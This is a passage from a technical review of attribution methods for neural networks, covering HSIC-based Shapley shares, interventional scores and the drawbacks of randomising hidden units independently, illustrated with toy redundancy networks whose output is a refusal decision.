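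This score is interventional if the assumed graph is correct. It varies the noise terms and lets their effects pass through the other features, which avoids unrealistic combinations of feature values. On two real data sets, zeroing the features it ranked as unimportant changed the network's output slightly less than zeroing those chosen by the other methods. However, Saha and colleagues analyse only inputs. A hidden unit in a deterministic network has no noise term of its own, so its intrinsic contribution would be 0 however much it affected the output.

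*Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) divides the HSIC between a set of features and an outcome into a share for each feature. The method removes a feature by replacing its kernel matrix with a matrix of ones, without changing the feature itself or rerunning a model. It computes exact shares for up to 1,000 features, whereas checking every subset becomes impractical at about 20. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2020) had earlier computed Shapley values from HSIC and distance correlation.

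When applied to recordings, both methods divide up only observed dependence, so A and B in the unused-copy network again get equal shares. When applied to randomised units, they divide up causal effects, but the shares still depend on the kernel. With Gaussian kernels of bandwidth 1, Mohammadi and colleagues' algorithm would give B a share of −0.22 times A's own HSIC, because including an irrelevant unit lowers the joint score. With the joint kernel that Novello and colleagues used for masks, B's share would be 0.

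### The price of randomising units independently

Randomising each unit independently breaks the relations that normally hold between units, so it creates activation patterns the network never produces. Suppose a layer of 4,096 units normally varies along only ten directions. If we draw each unit independently with the same variance, only 0.24 per cent of the variation lies along those ten directions. The scores then mostly measure how later layers respond to unfamiliar activations.

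Randomising all the units together can make an idle unit look important. Suppose we add a tie-breaking unit, C, to the redundancy network, so that the model refuses when at least two of A, B and C are 1. On real inputs A and B always agree, so C never affects the answer. If we randomise all three units independently, A and B disagree half the time, and C decides the outcome in those cases. Each unit then has 0.19 bits of MI with refusal. If we randomise only C, its information flow is 0 because A and B still agree.

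Randomising one unit at a time therefore solves the problem for C, but it still separates A from B when either is randomised. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) raises the general objection that measures based on perturbing a system may not describe the causal flow in the unperturbed system. It proposes a measure that requires no intervention.

We could keep the activations realistic by randomising A and B together, always giving them the same value. This would show that the pair controls refusal, but not which unit does so in the unused-copy network. A and B are always equal on real inputs, so any experiment on their activations that distinguishes their effects has to give them different values, which real inputs never produce.
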